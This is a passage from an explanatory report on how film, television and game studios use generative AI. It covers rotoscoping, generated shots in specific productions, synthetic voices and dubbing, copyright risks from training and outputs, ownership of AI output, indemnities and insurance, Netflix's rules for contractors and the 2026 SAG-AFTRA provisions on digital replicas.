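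AI can draw much of the outline. Isabelle, a senior freelancer in the Auckland study, said it gets an artist about 75 percent of the way, and "a talented artist can refine the rest". The time saved is probably less than 75 percent, since the remaining work is likely to include difficult details such as wisps of hair and blurred hands.

An executive at the effects company Digital Domain told the press that AI was already making progress in automating rotoscoping. But Tobias and Marcus, the two junior artists in the study, said they were still doing rotoscoping themselves. The researchers suggest that senior figures may be describing how they expect the work to change, or tools that have not yet reached every level of production.

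Some studios use tools such as CopyCat, which trains a model on the artist's own material, reducing concern about where the training data came from. The artist corrects a few frames by hand, and the model learns to make the same correction in the others. Clean-up can affect the final image. Viewers never see the outline around an actor, but a bad one leaves a visible edge. Machine learning has been used for related jobs, such as removing noise and enlarging images, for years.

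### Generated shots in finished series and films

The best-known generated shot in a major series is a collapsing building in *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science fiction series that Netflix released on 30 April 2025. The creators worked with Eyeline Studios, a production innovation group inside Netflix, according to the broadcasting trade site IBC. On an earnings call that July, Netflix co-CEO Ted Sarandos said the shot was the first generative AI final footage in a Netflix original (Shibu, 2025, *Netflix Co-CEO Says the Company Used AI on a TV Show*). He credited "AI-powered tools" without naming a model.

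Sarandos said the team finished the sequence ten times faster than it could have with traditional tools, and that the shot would not otherwise have been feasible on the show's budget, which Film Stories puts at $15 million. If the shot was not feasible without AI, nobody made a traditional version, so the speed comparison relies on an estimate. The budget claim is more useful because it suggests that AI added a shot to the series instead of making a planned one cheaper. Engadget's *Netflix is already using generative AI in its original shows* is more sceptical and describes the series as a prototype for how Netflix can avoid the cost of hiring VFX artists.

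*La Mesías*, a Spanish thriller from 2023, had used generated images on screen earlier, but it offers no evidence of a saving. In the fourth episode, a woman named Irene takes ketamine at a party and hallucinates for three minutes. Statues of the Virgin dance, angels come down the stairs and the guests lose their faces. The digital artist Alejandra G. López made the sequence with the image generator Stable Diffusion and ControlNet, an add-on that makes generated images follow the outlines and poses in filmed footage. López also trained small supplementary models on pictures that were free to use, belonged to the production company or came from the set. Another step put the face of Irene's teenage self over the adult actress's face.

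Dueñas Mohedas and Jiménez Alcarria, who interviewed López, report that this process alone took three months and noticeably raised the budget, to nearly €3 million. They don't make clear whether that figure covers the whole series or only part of the work. López kept some unplanned results because they looked good. Such accidents are easier to keep in a hallucination, because if a guest's face changes between two frames, viewers will put it down to the drug, whereas in an ordinary conversation they would notice a mistake.

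The American director Jon Erwin has gone further with AI in three productions. For *House of David*, a biblical series on Amazon Prime Video, the team used AI in 73 of 850 VFX shots, or about 9 percent, according to Allard School of Law's *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to life*. One of the tools was Runway, a video generator whose maker advertises that it brought complex scenes in episode six to life "in minutes". The company has an interest in promoting its product, and the claim presumably leaves out the time artists spent preparing material and choosing among the results.

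In the prequel, *The Old Stories: Moses* (2026), AI generated much of the architecture and desert, as well as the supernatural elements. According to the Miami Herald, the crew of 100 filmed all three episodes in Los Angeles in a week, while a traditional production would have needed months and several locations. Erwin told a conference that preparation took three weeks, according to TheWrap's *Hollywood's AI Appetite Has Sped Up*.

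AI doesn't account for all of that saving. The crew used a virtual production stage, where actors perform with digital backgrounds, and Erwin compared the method to those of *Avatar* and *The Mandalorian*, which avoided many real locations before video generators existed. The week of filming is also little indication of how long the effects took afterwards. Erwin is promoting a service as well as the series, because he runs Innovative Dreams, a company that works with the AI developer Luma AI. In Luma AI's announcement, he says he believes the project is the first generative AI workflow for final images at this scale.

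Erwin's film *Young Washington*, which reached American cinemas in July 2026, has about 100 shots that use AI. In one scene, George Washington and his companions nearly drown in an icy river. According to D'Silva (2026), in *Young Washington's Controversial AI Use Explained by Director*, the crew built a 50-foot pool in Ireland, added fake ice and filmed the actors on a raft in water that wasn't cold, and AI then extended the pool into a wide river. For another scene, Erwin filmed two crew members in street clothes and used AI to turn them into British soldiers. The film also has some generated establishing shots, wide views that show where a scene takes place, according to Hiru News.

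The tools were Luma, Magnific and Amazon's Project Nara. *Amazon's AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood* (2026) describes Project Nara as a production toolkit that Amazon MGM Studios is building on Amazon's cloud service. The work still needed five AI artists and an AI producer, and other scenes used conventional VFX. Erwin called the method "safer" and "more affordable". The safety claim is easier to accept, because nobody had to get into a freezing river and Erwin gave no figure for the saving.

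### Faces, voices and dubbing

AI can also alter a performance an actor has already given. Sarandos has claimed large savings from using it to make actors look younger in Netflix's *Pedro Páramo* (2024). He said the film's entire budget was about the same as the cost of the effects in *The Irishman* (2019), which also made its actors look younger. But the films came out five years apart and may have needed very different amounts of work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

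AI can be used to make very small changes to actors' voices. *The Brutalist* (2024) used software from the Ukrainian company Respeecher to improve its actors' pronunciation of Hungarian. The actors performed the lines, and the software changed some of the sounds. Few viewers could have identified the changes in the finished film.

In dubbing, usually one of the last jobs, AI can transcribe the dialogue, translate it, speak it in a synthetic voice and adjust the actor's lips to match. A person still needs to check that jokes work in the new language and that angry lines sound angry. A synthetic voice that imitates the original actor is a digital replica (a computer-made copy of a real performer's voice or likeness), and the studio will need permission to use it.

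### From code to voices in a game

Games share some production stages with films, but a finished game is a program that has to respond to the player, so different uses of AI reach the audience.

| Work | What AI can do | What a person still does | Does the player receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Write functions and explain errors | Decide what the code should do, review it and test it | Yes, unless it is for an internal tool |
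| Testing | Play a level repeatedly and look for crashes | Decide which faults matter and whether the game is fun | No |
| Placeholder art | Make temporary pictures, textures and text | Replace them before release | Not if everything goes to plan |
| Finished assets | Produce a first version of an image or 3D model | Match it to the game's style and make it simple enough to run quickly | Yes |
| Voices | Read written lines in a synthetic voice | Write the lines, supply the original voice and correct the delivery | Yes, unless an actor records them again |

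Code is a slightly different case in games than in film because some of it, such as the code for a character's jump, ships with the game, whereas a script that sorts a film's files stays at the studio. Programmers can still test game code and correct it line by line, and players don't see it directly, as they would a badly drawn hand. AI can also test a game by trying the same door 10,000 times overnight and reporting if it fails to open, but a designer still has to judge whether players would want to open it.

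Studios intend to discard AI-generated placeholder art, but it can end up in the released game if nobody remembers to remove it. In 2025 the Polish developer 11 bit studios admitted that its game *The Alters* had gone on sale with a piece of AI-generated text that a designer had used as a placeholder on a background graphic. The company said this was a mistake. It had also used AI to translate some late additions to the dialogue because it was short of time.

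GDC's survey found that few developers use generative AI for finished art. Part of the reason is that a 3D model has to be usable as well as look right. An animator needs to be able to bend its elbow, and the player's machine may have to draw 50 copies of it at once.

The Swedish developer Embark Studios used text-to-speech, based on recordings of real people, for most of the voices in its popular shooter *The Finals* (2023). Andreas Almström, an audio designer there, said the studio could have a voice-over for a new game mode within hours instead of months. That is the developer's own estimate, but it's plausible for short announcements, because nobody has to book an actor and a recording studio. Synthetic voices also suit the game's setting, a virtual game show, where a slightly artificial commentator is less distracting than in a drama.

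Neither company is close to the size of EA or Ubisoft. González (2026) writes in *La industria del videojuego se tambalea por el avance imparable* that large studios are also speeding up work on their next games by giving some of it to AI. Their use of AI will be easier to judge once those games are on sale.

### The productions and the 17 percent

These productions show that a major company can release work containing generated images, so a low adoption figure doesn't mean that doing so is impossible. They also suggest why someone at such a company might not know that AI was used. On *House of David*, 777 of the 850 effects shots did not use AI. The sequence in *La Mesías* lasts three minutes, less than 1 percent of the running time of the seven hour-long episodes. An artist could have worked on either series for months without touching the generated material.

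The number of productions using AI is a poor guide to the number of studios using it. *El Eternauta* and *Pedro Páramo* both count towards Netflix, and *House of David* and *Moses* both count towards Amazon, so the four titles represent only two companies. Netflix's 300-plus titles with generative AI would together add only one studio to Animum's figure.

Some of the most ambitious uses of AI don't count towards the 17 percent figure because they come from outside the major studios. Doug Liman used AI to make *Killing Satoshi*, a $70 million film about the creator of bitcoin (Zemler, 2026, *Inside Doug Liman's $70 Million AI-Made Movie*). In December 2026, a Los Angeles cinema began showing *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a feature by Zack London in which AI generated every image (CBS News, 2026, *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters*). Kévin Mendiboure made the short film *Catacombs* alone,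 using 3,229 AI generations in 242 hours (Dean, 2026, *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film*). He averaged about one generation every four and a half minutes, so even a film made this way takes a lot of human attention.

Examples can't show what percentage of studios use AI unless we also know which studios don't. The known cases are also a biased sample. Directors and executives publicise successes, especially if they sell the technology or need to impress investors, but they have little reason to announce that they threw away a month's work on generated shots. The reported savings are therefore probably larger than average. Other studios keep quiet about successful uses because they fear a backlash, which fits the secrecy Bahamonde describes.

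Viewers can't fill the gaps by looking at the screen. Erwin says that some people who criticised *Young Washington* had confused conventional effects with AI. Sánchez (2026) names the Indian epic *Ramayana* among the most prominent commercial films to use generative AI, but knowing that a film used it doesn't show how much it was used. The most common uses, such as scripts that check for missing frames, leave nothing visible on screen, and studios are unlikely to announce them.

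## What copyright risks does a studio take on?

A studio that puts AI-generated material into a film or game runs two main copyright risks. The material may resemble somebody else's work, and the studio may be unable to stop others from copying the material. The more publicized lawsuits, over how AI developers trained their models, mostly threaten those developers. Contracts and insurance can shift some of the cost of a claim, but common exclusions apply to much of what professional artists do with AI output.

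### Did the developer train the model lawfully?

A developer trains an image or video generator by storing copies of millions of pictures or clips and using them to adjust the model's numbers. In the United States, copying protected works without permission is infringement unless it counts as fair use, an exception that courts apply case by case. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market.

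The first US appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. Ross Intelligence had used summaries from Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw, to build a competing search tool, which was not a generator. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled that this was infringement and called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Opinions differ on how far the reasoning extends. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, holds that generative AI defendants should be worried (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. The ruling is an uncertain guide for film because Ross built a direct substitute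 for the database it had copied from, and most pictures from an image generator don't replace any particular film.

Two trial judges in California had already ruled on text generators in 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge accepted training on books that Anthropic had bought, but not its library of pirated copies. Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright payout in US history according to LexisNexis. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, according to the law professor Contreras (2026), the judge thought such training would usually not be fair use but found for Meta because the authors' lawyers had argued the case poorly. The judge was concerned about market dilution, in which a model floods the market with new works that compete with the originals without copying them.

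The US government has since taken the developers' side. On 1 September 2026 the Department of Justice told the New York court hearing a group of cases against OpenAI that training is fair use and that dilution is a "deeply flawed" theory. It argued that works that merely share a genre with the originals don't cause the kind of market harm that counts against fair use, according to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026) on the law blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The court doesn't have to agree. Copyhype (2026) reports that it has also received 56 briefs from other outsiders, including one against OpenAI from the actors' and writers' unions.

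The most important case for film studios is still at the evidence stage. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which runs a popular image generator, in June 2025. Warner Bros. filed its own suit that September, and the court combined the two. An order of 29 September 2026 requires Midjourney to copy all the images and video used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model to cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). A named person must also declare under penalty of perjury that the company has left nothing out. The data should show which films Midjourney copied, but the court must still decide whether fair use excuses the copying.

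A studio that only uses a generator didn't make the copies used to train it, so a rights holder would find it hard to sue the studio over them. But if a court ordered the developer to withdraw the model halfway through a production, the studio's artists might be unable to make new shots that matched the old ones. A studio that trains a model itself, or trains an existing one further on extra material, makes copies and can be sued directly.

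Some AI tools used to make released series are already the subject of a lawsuit. In July 2026 a car photography company, Evox Productions, sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt, alleging that they had trained image generators on at least 100,000 of its photos, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. The makers of *House of David* used Runway, and the hallucination in *La Mesías* came from Stability's Stable Diffusion, but Evox is not suing either production.

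### The European opt-out

European Union law has no general fair use exception, but a 2019 directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) if they have lawful access and the rights holder hasn't opted out. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions have a separate exception for scientific research, and rights holders can't opt out of that one.

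For material on the open internet, the opt-out should be machine-readable. A studio could, for example, add an instruction to its website's robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated programs may collect. This works poorly for famous films, because their stills and clips also appear on thousands of sites the studio doesn't control.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, even if they train the models elsewhere, as The Next Web's *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers’ copyright fight* (2026) explains. A developer could therefore breach EU rules with training that a US court accepts as fair use, and a studio that works in both places might lose access to the developer's tool in one of them.

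European courts are still working out the limits of the data mining exception. Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2025) reports that in November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, in a case about ChatGPT. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that the exception didn't cover this. If other courts apply the same reasoning to pictures, a model that can reproduce a film still almost exactly might itself contain an unlawful copy. Copyhype also reports that Germany, Spain and nine other EU countries asked the European Commission in November 2026 to propose new copyright legislation for AI.

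### Studios as claimants and users

The studios suing Midjourney also use AI, and Midjourney has made this part of its defence. It argued in 2025 that they can't profit from generative AI while attacking the way developers train it. In June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. to hand over some data on their AI use, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. The judge rejected Midjourney's broader requests as irrelevant or privileged, but the company was still pressing for more in July (Moon, 2026, *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court*).

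The studios' complaint is that Midjourney didn't have permission, so suing it is consistent with working with another developer. In December 2025 Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to license its characters for the video generator Sora, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI has since withdrawn the Sora app, but the deal may still help Disney in court as evidence of a paid licensing market that unlicensed generators could harm.

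The studios' position is harder to defend if their own artists use models trained on other people's work without permission. A win over Midjourney could make the AI tools they use more expensive or force some off the market. If the studios lose, they keep the tools but may have to accept that anyone can train models on their films. The June order also gives their lawyers a reason to be cautious about casual experiments, because an artist's Midjourney account could become evidence for the other side.

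### Does the output copy a protected work?

An AI model's output can infringe copyright even if the model was trained lawfully. US courts ask whether the defendant copied the original and whether the result is substantially similar to its protected parts. Copyright doesn't protect ideas or styles, so a generated dragon doesn't infringe just because it has wings and breathes fire. The risk begins when it has the same head, markings and proportions as someone else's dragon.

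Using AI makes it harder for a studio to defend itself against an infringement claim. An artist who independently draws something similar to an existing creature hasn't infringed, because they didn't copy it. If the artist generates the creature with AI, they may never have seen the original, but the model may have been trained on it. The artist usually has no way to check, and not knowing is no defence to infringement, although it can reduce the damages.

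A user can get a protected character without asking for one. The studios allege that Midjourney can produce their characters from a very simple prompt that doesn't name them, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back*. Their suits against Midjourney and the Chinese video company MiniMax focus on such outputs, unlike most earlier AI cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025). If the studios prove that such a simple prompt is enough, that will also be evidence that their own artists could infringe by accident.

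In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, agreed to rehear a case that will probably lead it to rewrite its test for similarity, according to Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from June 2026* (2026). Studio lawyers approving a design now can't be sure which test a court in California will apply when the film comes out.

Statutory damages for a single image may be modest. If the owner registered the work in time, US law allows $750 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. That maximum is 0.15 percent of a $100 million film's budget. But the owner can instead claim actual losses and the studio's profits from the infringement, and can also ask the court to stop the release. If a creature based on the image appears in 200 finished shots, replacing it could cost far more than statutory damages.

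Another dispute in the Midjourney case could affect who rights holders sue. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court limited the liability of internet service providers for their customers' infringement. Midjourney argues that this decision defeats the studios' claim that the company contributes to its users' infringement. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' reply that they can still sue over the intentional promotion of infringement. PayAuthors reported in October that the judge had not yet ruled. If Midjourney won on this point, the studios could still claim that it infringes directly, but rights holders would have more reason to pursue users. A major studio is an attractive target because it can pay.

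### The ByteDance agreement

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, released the video generator Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, and users were soon sharing clips of Marvel and Star Wars characters. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter. The letter was the association's first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

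In August the Motion Picture Association (MPA) and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding on safeguards for Seedance and the image generator Seedream. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) reproduces statements from both, but neither statement describes the safeguards. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* points out that the agreement deals with outputs much more than training and isn't a licence, so the studios don't appear to be paid for any films ByteDance used.

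The agreement gives a studio using Seedance the least protection against its greatest risk, which is copying work that its artists don't recognise. A filter that blocks Iron Man prevents a mistake that almost any artist would notice. It is unlikely to catch a creature copied from an illustrator's online portfolio, and the illustrator isn't a member of the MPA.

### Can the studio own the output?

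Ownership matters most for designs that a studio wants to reuse. Few people would copy a generated sky that is on screen for two seconds, but a popular creature can appear in sequels, games and toys. If copyright doesn't protect the creature's design, a competitor may be free to sell a similar toy.

US copyright requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with an AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author, and the Copyright Office refused. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld that refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, according to *AI Copyright Lawsuit Tracker* (2026). That leaves the ruling in place but doesn't mean the justices endorsed it. The appeals court didn't decide how much a person must contribute when using AI as a tool, which is the question that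 matters to a studio.

In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control over how current AI systems turn an idea into a picture for copyright to protect the result. In one of the report's examples, a generated image of a cat in a robe reading a newspaper, the user chose the subject, but the system determined details such as the cat's breed and pose. The Office doesn't think writing more prompts solves this. In 2023 it refused to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image for which the artist Jason Allen said he had entered at least 624 prompts, after he declined to exclude the AI-generated material from his claim.

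The Office does accept human work that remains visible in the result, which can include a drawing the artist gave the system, changes the artist made afterwards, or a creative arrangement of generated pieces. Courts aren't bound by the Office's view, but the Office decides what to register, and the owner of a US work normally can't sue for infringement until the Office has registered the work or refused to.

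Suppose a concept artist asks an image generator for a six-legged swamp predator with translucent skin. The artist picks one of 20 results, paints a new head and bone crest, adds a pattern of scars, and leaves the body and legs almost untouched.

| Part of the design | Protection in the US | Protection in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| The idea of a six-legged swamp predator | No, because copyright doesn't protect ideas | No, for the same reason |
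| The generated body and legs | Almost certainly not | Doubtful, unless the artist's own creative choices shaped them |
| The choice of one picture out of 20 | Not by itself | Probably not by itself |
| The new head and crest | Yes, if they are original | Yes, if they are original |
| The scars | Yes, if the pattern is creative enough | Yes, if the pattern is creative enough |

A competitor in the US could probably copy the AI-generated body but not the head the artist designed. To register copyright in the design, the studio would have to disclose the generated parts and leave them out of its claim. It should therefore keep the original AI output and the artist's layered files to show which parts the artist made. If the artist had begun with a detailed drawing and used AI only to add texture and light, the studio would have a stronger claim, because the artist would have designed the body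 as well.

A 3D model made from an AI-generated picture isn't automatically protected by copyright. In 2008 a US appeals court denied copyright in digital models of Toyota cars because the modellers had reproduced the cars without adding anything original. A modeller who faithfully follows the generated body might face the same objection, but one who has to invent the creature's back and joints, which the picture doesn't show, has a better claim to those parts. Copyright can also protect the way an animator makes the creature move, and the finished film keeps its copyright even if one design in it is partly AI-generated.

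The EU has no equivalent of the Copyright Office to examine such claims, and copyright there doesn't depend on registration. Courts ask whether the work is its author's "own intellectual creation", meaning it reflects the author's free and creative choices. That test makes it easier to argue that very detailed instructions are enough, but a studio might not learn whether the argument works until it sues someone. In 2023 a Prague court rejected a claim to an image made with DALL-E because the claimant hadn't proved that his own creative work had produced it.

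Game developers are already in court over the ownership of AI-generated characters. Copyhype describes a lawsuit over the "Italian Brainrot" characters, AI-generated internet memes that appear in the video game *Steal a Brainrot*. A French talent agency that represents the memes' creators says they hold the copyright, and the game companies have asked a Californian court to rule on that claim. Weak copyright protection would make it easier for these companies to use the memes, but it would also make it easier for competitors to copy characters the companies generate themselves.

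### Who pays if something goes wrong?

A studio normally proves its rights through the chain of title, the documents showing that a producer owns or has licensed every part of a work. For a film of a novel, these include the author's agreement to sell the film rights and contracts with the screenwriter, artists, composers and VFX companies. A distributor checks them before release because one missing signature could let somebody claim a share of the film or block it.

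AI output leaves a gap in this chain. The artist can sign over the rights in a repainted head, but perhaps nobody has any rights in the generated body. The AI developer's terms don't fill the gap. OpenAI's terms, for instance, have assigned to the user its rights, "if any", in the output. This is enough to stop OpenAI from claiming the image, but it can't create a copyright.

Distributors also usually want the producer to have errors and omissions insurance, which pays for claims that a film has infringed copyright, defamed somebody or invaded their privacy. A common policy covers up to $1 million for one claim and $3 million in total. The insurer asks how the producer cleared the rights, and if it isn't satisfied, it may charge more, exclude the AI material or refuse cover. Insurers are getting more cautious about AI outside film too. In January 2026 the American insurance data company Verisk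 introduced standard wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. Those aren't film policies, but the change shows that a studio can't assume its existing insurance covers AI.

VFX contractors often carry much of the risk. Their contracts with studios typically require them to promise that their work is original and to pay if it isn't. A company such as Framestore could therefore be liable for a claim over one AI-generated background in a film it doesn't own, and that claim might cost more than the company earned from the shot. This helps explain why contractors experiment with AI but restrict it on client projects. It may also be why so many of Animum's respondents named intellectual property and legislation as a barrier.

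The AI developers OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Adobe all promise to pay for some copyright claims against business customers, a promise known as an indemnity. The terms vary but commonly exclude free and experimental versions, outputs the customer should have known were infringing, and cases in which the customer switched off a filter or uploaded material without permission. Many also exclude trademark claims, which could matter if a claim involves a recognisable character.

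Another exclusion conflicts with the rules on ownership. OpenAI's business terms, for example, have excluded from indemnity any output that the customer modified or combined with other companies' products. Film artists routinely do both. In the creature example, repainting the head gives the studio something to own, but the studio may lose its indemnity by doing so. Large customers can negotiate better terms, so a studio the size of Netflix is in a much stronger position than a small contractor.

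Some of the most useful tools come with no indemnity. An artist who downloads a free model to run in ComfyUI often has no paid contract with the developer, so the studio or contractor has to bear the cost of a copyright claim. Even a good indemnity covers only money, so the studio would still have to find a way to replace, say, 200 shots before the premiere.

### Does licensed training data remove the risk?

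Some developers train only on material they own or have permission to use. According to Copyhype, a group of AI start-ups told the court in the OpenAI case that this is commercially viable. The start-ups have an interest in saying so, since they sell products built on licensed content or help creators license their work. Adobe advertises its image generator Firefly as trained on licensed and public-domain material. A good licence largely settles the dispute over training and probably makes a developer more willing to offer an indemnity.

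The studio still has to check what "licensed" means. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5 percent of the images Adobe had used to train Firefly were AI-generated, including some from Midjourney. People had uploaded them to Adobe's stock library, so Adobe had permission from the uploaders but not from the artists whose work Midjourney may have used. A similar problem affects many models that studios describe as their own. The pictures used to train the supplementary models for *La Mesías* were cleared, but those models ran on top of Stable Diffusion, whose developer is in court over its training data.

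Training on licensed data makes copying less likely but doesn't rule it out. A licence to train on a photograph doesn't necessarily allow a studio to put something very similar in a film. An artist can also introduce protected material, for example by uploading a competitor's concept art and asking for "something like this", and the developer can't prevent that infringement, however careful it is.

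Training data makes even less difference to ownership, since human authorship depends on what the artist contributed. If Disney trained a model only on its own films and generated a new creature from a prompt, the Copyright Office would treat the creature much like one from Midjourney. But if the model produces a picture of Mickey Mouse in a version that Disney still owns, Disney can use its existing copyright to stop others from copying the character, even though it may have no new copyright in the picture.

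Few companies own enough material to train a capable video model from scratch, and even a large studio may not have the right to use everything in its archive. Its films contain licensed songs, other people's artworks and performances by actors, whose consent is a separate matter. Contractors have an even harder time. Framestore has worked on films for many competing studios, but the finished shots generally belong to those clients, who are unlikely to let it train a model on their shots and use that model on a competitor's film.

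## Who decides whether staff may use AI on a production?

An artist who wants to put an AI-generated image in a film usually needs permission from both their employer and the client that commissioned the work. Union contracts add conditions if the image shows a performer, and stores, awards bodies and regulators may expect the producer to disclose the use of AI or explain it. An artist who asks ChatGPT to explain an error message needs at most the employer's permission. This difference probably accounts for much of the gap between the 63 percent of professionals who use AI in their work and the 17 percent of studios that use it directly in production.

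An effects artist at a VFX contractor might be working on an unreleased film for a streaming service. The crew has filmed an actress on a quay in front of a green screen, and the artist wants to use an image generator to put a ruined harbour behind her.

### The employer

Fifteen percent of Animum's respondents work at studios that ban generative AI completely, so staff there cannot get permission to use it. A ban is easy to explain and saves the studio from checking every new tool. But it also stops an artist from generating a rough image of a harbour for internal use, which carries much less risk than generating a final image.

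Other studios keep a list of approved tools. Before a studio adds an image generator, someone has to check where the provider stores uploads, whether it trains on them, and what its copyright terms are. Approval may cover only one kind of account or one purpose. For example, a studio might let artists make mood boards through its business account but forbid them to use the same generator through a personal account, because the provider makes different promises about the data even if the model is the same.

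Those promises matter because the artist would get a better match by uploading a frame of the actress, so that the generator could imitate the light and camera angle. The provider may then keep the frame and the generated picture in the artist's account history, and some of its staff may be able to open them when investigating abuse. It may also use the frame to train later models. The terms for consumer accounts often allow this unless the user opts out, while those for business accounts usually forbid it.

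Training is probably one of the less likely ways for the frame to leak, because a model rarely reproduces a picture that appeared only once among the millions in its training data. A stolen password is a simpler route. But the contractor may break its confidentiality agreement as soon as the artist uploads the frame, even if no outsider sees it.

Local software such as ComfyUI avoids the upload, and the studio can disconnect the computers that run it from the internet. This protection depends on the setup, because ComfyUI can also send work to online models. An add-on written by a stranger may also contain malicious code, so someone still has to decide what artists can install. Running the software locally also won't satisfy a client who doesn't want a generated harbour in the film.

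### The client

Netflix has published unusually detailed rules for the companies that make its films and series. The rules also apply to "partner vendors", which TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* says might include subcontractors. Our artist's employer would be such a subcontractor.

A production has to tell its Netflix contact about any planned use of generative AI. TVBEurope lists five conditions for the low-risk uses:

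- The output doesn't copy identifiable features of material the production doesn't own, or infringe copyright.
- The tool doesn't store, reuse or train on the production's inputs or outputs.
- Where possible, the tool runs in a secure business environment.
- The generated material is temporary and doesn't form part of the finished work.
- Nobody uses AI to replace or generate performances, or work covered by a union, without consent.

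Anyone who answers "no" or "unsure" to any of these has to ask Netflix before going ahead, according to the extract that Willison (2025) reproduces. Cineuropa lists mood boards, reference images and temporary mock-ups among the uses Netflix allows. According to Marketing Mind, Netflix always requires written approval for finished material and for uses involving a performer's likeness, personal data or someone else's intellectual property. It also restricts what artists can feed into an AI tool, including unreleased material.

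For the harbour, the rules work out roughly as follows.

| What the artist wants to do | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Generate harbours from a written description for a mood board | Yes, once Netflix knows about it |
| Generate a temporary harbour so the director can judge the composition | Yes, once Netflix knows about it |
| Upload an unreleased frame to get a better match | Only with Netflix's approval |
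| Put the generated harbour in the finished shot | Only with Netflix's written approval |
| Change the actress's face or voice | Only with Netflix's written approval and her consent |

An artist could easily get the third case wrong, because the harbour may be just as temporary as the one in the second case, but the artist has sent out a frame of the film to make it. Running the generator locally would remove most of that problem, but the artist would still need written approval to keep the harbour in the finished shot.

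Netflix says more than 300 of its titles have used generative AI, so it clearly does give approval. But permission for one film doesn't make the generator a standard part of the contractor's pipeline. A contractor like Framestore works for several competing clients. If one client accepts generated backgrounds and another forbids them, the contractor has to avoid using the tool on the second client's film.

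Asking also takes time, because the artist will probably have to go through a supervisor and a producer, who then contacts Netflix. For a background that is on screen for two seconds, it may be quicker to paint the harbour by hand.

Netflix can't watch every contractor's screens, so it relies on contractors to report what they do. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, copyright litigator Mark Lezama made this point when the guidance came out. He thought the rules could reduce Netflix's legal and reputational risk, but only if its partners followed them.

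### Actors, writers and directors

The Hollywood actors' and writers' contracts matter once the artist uses AI on a performance or a script, but they don't restrict using it to create an empty harbour. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, has a film and television agreement with the major studios that runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that members voted to accept it.

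Suppose the director now wants the actress to turn around and shout a line she never recorded. The artist would have to make a digital replica of her. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) explains that, under terms dating from 2023, the producer owns the replica but can't use it without her consent and, in most cases, further payment. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*, payment for a replica made in connection with a performer's job depends on how many days they would have worked in person, so the producer can't save the actress's wages by using her replica instead.

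The 2026 agreement closes some gaps that better technology had opened. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), written before the vote, describes the changes. A replica now gets the same protection whether the producer made it by scanning the performer or from footage shot for the film. Producers can still alter a performance without new consent if the result stays within what the performer did or what the script required, but the script only counts if the performer had received it by the last day of performing the scene. If the writers add a line a month later, the producer needs the performer's consent to insert it.

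Studios can also use replicas they didn't create, such as one the performer already owns. Producers could previously negotiate any price for these, but now have to pay at least the daily minimum for an actor. The performer also receives residuals (further payments when a work is reused) if an ordinary performance would have earned them.

The contract makes an exception for dubbing. Producers can use a replica to translate a performance into another language without the performer's consent, unless the film or series starts principal photography on or after 1 July 2027.

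Some terms affect the effects artist directly. Producers have to restrict replica access to people with a legitimate business need and make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised copying. An artist who uploaded the actress's replica to a personal AI account could put the producer in breach, even if nothing leaked. Before asking to scan someone, producers also need a business reason they can explain. During a strike, they can't use a replica for work that requires the performer's consent and that the performer could refuse to do.

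The artist might instead want to fill the quay with people who don't exist. The agreement has separate rules for a "synthetic", an AI-generated character that looks like a human performer but isn't recognisable as a real performer and doesn't have a real person's voice. Studios agree not to give synthetics human roles unless they bring "significant additional value" to the film. The producer has to notify the union and bargain with it. If they can't agree, the union can seek damages from an arbitrator, and these can exceed what a human would have earned in the role.

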